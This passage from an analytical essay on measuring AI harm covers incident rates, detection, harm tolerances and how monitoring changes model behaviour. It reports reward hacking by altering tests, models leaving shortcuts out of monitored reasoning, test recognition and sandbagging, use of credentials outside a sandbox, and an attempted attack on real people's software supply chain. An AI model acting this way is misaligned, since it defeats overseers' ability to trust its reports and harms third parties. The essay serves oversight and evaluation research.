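A regulator that received only the reports could not tell whether a rise came from more use, worse behaviour or better detection. If it also knew the number of runs, it could recognise growth in use, because reports per million runs would stay the same. To distinguish worse behaviour from better detection, it would also need to know how thoroughly the developer had searched.

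The cybersecurity incidents show how detection alone can raise the count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts. When staff checked that set in August, they found a fourth incident, from January, so an event seven months old raised the count by a third. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

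Dividing incidents by transcripts gives a rate of one in 47,000 for the first search and one in 120 million for the last. The rates differ so much mainly because the first search covered cybersecurity tests in which the model might have reached the internet, while the last covered many kinds of transcript, most of which showed no sign of internet access. The first search's 141,000 transcripts are therefore the better measure of exposure. All four incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet although their instructions described a simulation without access. Because the incidents share a cause, even the higher rate is hard to generalise to other settings.

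Exposure can also fall. After the police tip and similar cases, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. If it reports fewer such incidents while the suspension lasts, the most likely reason is that its models had fewer chances to cause them.

The share of incidents that a search detects is the hardest part to estimate. The search of 481 million transcripts found all four known incidents again, which is mildly reassuring. But a search that catches only half of all incidents would do this one time in 16. Developers could get a better estimate by planting realistic fake incidents in the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

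Comparing two independent searches could also give an estimate of the total number of incidents. Suppose one search finds 30 incidents, another finds 20, and ten appear in both. The second search found a third of the incidents the first found. If it finds a third of all incidents, there are about 60, and the two searches together have found 40 of them. This method underestimates the total if both searches miss the same kinds of incident, which is likely if the same AI model reviews the transcripts each time.

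### Harm spread across many users

Some low-severity harms continue across a large population without a clear beginning or end, so there are no separate incidents to count. Gomez and colleagues call these harms standing conditions. Their main example is psychological harm from chatbots. They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. OpenAI's announcement, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), gave that figure for signs of psychosis or mania alone. It gave a separate figure of about 0.15% for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be more than a million people a week.

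These figures describe ChatGPT users, many of whom may have been in distress before they opened it. The share could rise because the chatbot makes people feel worse, because more people in distress turn to it for help, or because users feel safer talking about suicide. It could fall because users learn to hide suicidal thoughts to avoid a scripted reply.

OpenAI also measures "undesired responses", the share of replies in sensitive conversations that fall short of the behaviour it wants. It reported that an update had reduced them by 65% to 80%. This is a process measure, like the share of women who receive the correct treatment. It shows whether the model follows OpenAI's guidance, but it could stand in for lives saved only if somebody had measured how much a better reply lowers the risk of suicide, if at all.

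Measuring suicides prevented would require a comparison group and records of deaths. If one in 1,000 of these users would die by suicide within a year, and better replies would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a trial would need about 1.5 million people in each group to have 80% power, by the formula that Lilford and colleagues use. ChatGPT is one of the few services with enough users, but OpenAI doesn't normally learn when a user dies. OpenAI also couldn't ethically give half of the users in a trial replies it believed to be worse, though it could introduce an improvement to randomly chosen users first.

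### Setting a tolerance

Rules designed for single events are hard to apply to ongoing harms. People use chatbots in many countries at once, so psychological harm from chatbots always meets a cross-border criterion. A regulator would have to either escalate it permanently, which would soon make escalation meaningless, or never escalate it.

Gomez and colleagues propose borrowing a method from finance. Banks expect some fraud, monitor their losses against a baseline, and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. AI developers would first agree on categories of harm, then monitor them continuously, then set tolerances. A sudden spike, a sustained increase or the crossing of a fixed threshold would trigger a report.

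Shared categories matter because each developer now measures something different. Anthropic analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for "disempowerment potential", roughly the risk that a conversation weakens a user's control over their own beliefs and decisions. It found severe potential in fewer than one in 1,000 interactions, and the rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. These figures can't show whether Claude is safer than ChatGPT. Growth in the number of conversations can't explain a rise in the rate, but a change in who uses Claude, or for what, could.

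The right tolerance depends on how many cases the developer expects. Suppose it checks a random sample of a million users each week and normally finds warning signs in 0.07% of them, or 700. Chance typically moves that count by about √700, or 26. An alarm set at three times that variation above the baseline would go off at about 780 cases, an 11% rise. With a sample of 10,000 users, the baseline would be seven cases and the alarm would go off at 15, so the rate would have to roughly double before the developer noticed.

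If the developer checked every user and normally found 500,000 cases, chance variation would be only about 0.14%. Almost any change would be statistically significant, including one caused by a school holiday or a news story about suicide. The developer would therefore have to set the tolerance according to how large a change is worth investigating. It would also need to rerun old conversations through any new detection software, since a software update could look like a change in users.

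A baseline can also make existing harm look acceptable. If the first measurements already include serious harm caused by the chatbot, an alarm that responds only to change will miss it. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that organisations often come to treat quiet AI failures as normal before they recognise them as hazards. A developer that updates its baseline every month could do the same with a slow increase. Harm growing at 2% a month would rise by 27% in a year without setting off an alarm that triggers at an 11% rise. A fixed ceiling on the rate of harm would catch this, but an outside body should set it, because a developer would have an obvious reason to set it high.

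## When measurement changes what the AI system does

A baseline or a ceiling on harm is useful only while the indicator keeps the same relation to the harm. With AI systems, measurement can change that relation. If a developer trains a model to score well on an indicator, the score can improve while the behaviour it is meant to measure does not. If a model recognises a test, its results may not reflect how it behaves in ordinary use.

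### A penalty on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers use other AI models to check this text for signs of misconduct. One form of misconduct is reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the automatic check on its work without doing the task. For example, a model that has to repair a program might alter the tests that the program must pass. The reasoning often reveals reward hacking, but models also leave things out of it, as Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) warned.

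*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model, according to a passage from Google's safety report that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of related terms, fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

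In this kind of training, the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the model becomes more likely to repeat what it did in high-scoring attempts. Suppose an attempt earns one point for passing the check, and honest attempts pass half the time while shortcuts pass 90% of the time. Honest work then earns 0.5 points on average and a shortcut earns 0.9. A penalty of 0.6 points for mentioning a shortcut lowers its average to 0.3, less than honest work earns. But a shortcut that the model doesn't mention still earns 0.9, so training favours taking shortcuts without mentioning them. Penalising the shortcut itself would work better, but the grader would then need a way to detect shortcuts without relying on the model's reasoning.

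Google's researchers had a second measure of this kind. They looked at the model's solutions for characteristics associated with reward hacking, and these became 26% more common. Suppose the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, and that the model had taken them in 10% of its attempts at the start:

| Per 10,000 attempts | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts that the model mentioned | 888 | 801 |
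| Shortcuts that it did not mention | 112 | 459 |
| Honest attempts | 9,000 | 8,740 |
| Chance that an attempt with no mention was a shortcut | 1.2% | 5.0% |

On these assumptions, the model mentioned only about 10% fewer shortcuts, so most of the 61% fall in related terms probably came from writing less about each one. Reasoning with no mention of a shortcut also became weaker evidence of honest work. This violates Prentice's condition, because the same indicator value went with more bad behaviour after training than before.

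In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about equally often throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning shortcuts, but not that it caused the extra shortcuts, which the model might have learned anyway because they passed the check. The second measure could also undercount shortcuts, since some may leave no trace in the solution.

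### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute warned that several of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

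A model can consider that it might be in a test and still behave as it would have anyway, so Anthropic also looks for cases in which suspicion affects what the model does. An investigator examines the model's internal activity, and an AI judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that the awareness is connected to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 96% and the 43% come from different tests and measure different things, so subtracting one from the other does not show how often suspicion makes no difference.

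Anthropic says the growing suspicion makes its models' real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The company expects the problem to worsen as models become more capable, the Macedonian site Denar.mk reports in *Anthropic шокираше*.

The same release included a result that shows how large the uncertainty can be. Anthropic put Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to limit what a model can reach. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Chance accounts for an error of less than one percentage point either way. Suspicion could matter much more. If s is the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, then

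observed rate = s × rate when suspicious + (1 − s) × rate when not suspicious

If the model never broke out when suspicious, the rate in the remaining runs would be 3.1%/(1 − s), where s is the share of runs in which it was suspicious. That is 5.4% if s is 43%, and 78% if s is 96%. If it broke out only when suspicious, the rate in the remaining runs would be zero. These are extreme cases, and the two values of s come from other tests, but they show that a rate measured precisely over 1,800 scenarios can be far from the rate when the model is not suspicious.

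A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual or hide what it can do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally behaved "unusually well" after recognising a test, according to an Anthropic document quoted in Tangermann's *Anthropic Safety Researchers Run Into Trouble*. O'Brien warns in *Evaluation Awareness* that some models could deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities, which would make an uplift study look reassuring.

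An AI system can also behave worse when told it is being graded. In an Anthropic experiment described in Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst-designed graded tasks they could find. The model still refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but the researchers could get it to help by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible. An obvious test would therefore have overstated how harmfully this model responded to ordinary users.

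An evaluator can estimate how a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour by running the same scenarios with and without that suspicion. Some researchers add or remove the suspicion by altering the model's internal activity. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing it increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it had the opposite effect. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic says little about the size or direction of this effect in Mythos 5.2. Without that information, readers know that the test results are uncertain but not which way to adjust them.

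Bad results also deserve more weight than good ones. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in July 2026 that a clean result offers little reassurance if the model can recognise an audit and hide its aims. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July, Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the setting is simulated.

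### Staff under observation

The post *where we are on evaluation awareness* likens the problem to the observer effect. In some ways, AI systems respond to observation much as human staff do. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them a monitor was watching. After their coaches had left, birth attendants in the BetterBirth trial gave oxytocin promptly less often. In both cases, an evaluator who sees only observed behaviour may estimate unobserved behaviour poorly.

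Training a model on a score differs from paying a person a bonus for it. A hospital manager with a bonus for one task may neglect the tasks that nobody measures, but the bonus works through her choices. She still knows what good care is and may care about her patients, and a colleague can ask her what went wrong. A developer can train a model directly on the score, over a huge number of attempts, until the model's tendencies change. The change then affects every copy. An auditor misled by one nurse can still learn from the other nurses' records, but if a model has learned to leave its shortcuts out of its records, all its copies will tend to do the same.

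Models are in one respect easier to study than a nurse attending a birth, which can't be repeated. An evaluator can run the same model through the same scenario thousands of times and change only the sign that somebody is watching.

### Keeping an indicator informative

The most direct remedy is a held-out indicator, which the developer measures but never uses to train the model. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Google's policy of not training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. Google does use the monitors' findings to repair its training tasks. If a monitor detects a model altering its tests, engineers can make the tests impossible to alter. Trying to alter them then brings no reward, so the model has no incentive to hide the attempt.

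A developer that doesn't train against the indicator gives up what looks like the quickest way to stop bad behaviour. It has to find and repair the cause, which takes longer and may not be possible before a release. Even then, the indicator can slowly become less useful, because a developer that trains ten versions and releases the one with the fewest alarms may be choosing the version whose shortcuts are hardest to detect. This selection has a much weaker effect than training, but the effect grows each time the developer uses the indicator to choose a version.

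Suppose a developer trains a model on 80 test scenarios and sets aside 20 similar ones. If failures fall from 10% to 2% on the 80 but only from 10% to 8% on the 20, the model has mostly learned those particular scenarios. An outside organisation can also keep and run the test, as the security startup Gray Swan did for reward hacking. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 across 25 scenarios. These rates will remain informative only if developers don't train on the scenarios. Even at 0.8%, an agent with 50 opportunities to cheat each day would cheat at least once on about a third of days.

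Developers can also combine measures that fail in different ways, as Google did when it compared the reasoning with the solutions. If each of two monitors misses 20% of shortcuts and their failures are independent, only 4% get past both. But two monitors that both read the written reasoning may both miss a shortcut that the model never mentions, so the second adds little. Monitoring internal activity as well could catch suspicion that a model doesn't express, but Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, says that outside evaluators would need deeper access to the models to do this. Extra monitors also produce more false alarms for people to check. Two monitors that each flag 1% of harmless runs could together produce nearly 20,000 false alarms per million runs.

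Another remedy is to make tests resemble real use, which Anthropic said it needed to do after the trouble with Sonnet 4.5. A test with real websites and people is more convincing than a simulation, but one drawback is that a model that misbehaves in it can do real harm, as Mythos 5's attempted attack showed. When Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, it made them safer but probably less like ordinary use.

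Making tests realistic also helps least with the rarest harms. Suppose 100 real conversations a year give a model the chance to help with a catastrophic attack, and developers run 10,000 tests that look exactly like them. About 99% of such conversations would be tests, so a model could reasonably infer from the subject alone that it is probably being tested. For a common task such as repairing a program, most cases are real, so a realistic test is much harder to recognise.

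A developer can avoid imitating deployment by reviewing a random sample of real conversations or agent runs, though the model may still mistake real use for a test. This review can happen only after the model is in use and could already have caused harm. By the rule of three, a reviewer would need about 300,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000. Anthropic also reviews transcripts of use inside the company, which it can do before release, but its employees probably use the models differently from the public, and few are likely to be determined misusers.

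Privacy limits these samples further. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic keeps some business customers' data for 30 days for safety monitoring and has agreed to keep none from others. Anthropic is testing a system that runs automated monitoring on records in the customer's own infrastructure. A 30-day limit makes quick review important. Anthropic took 72 days to discover its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police, and a customer's records might no longer exist after that long.

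Large samples also require automatic detectors, which miss some cases. The AI Security Institute tested its cheating detector against examples that people had found by hand, and treats the detector's counts as lower bounds. Those examples were probably the easier ones to notice, so the detector may miss more than this test suggests.
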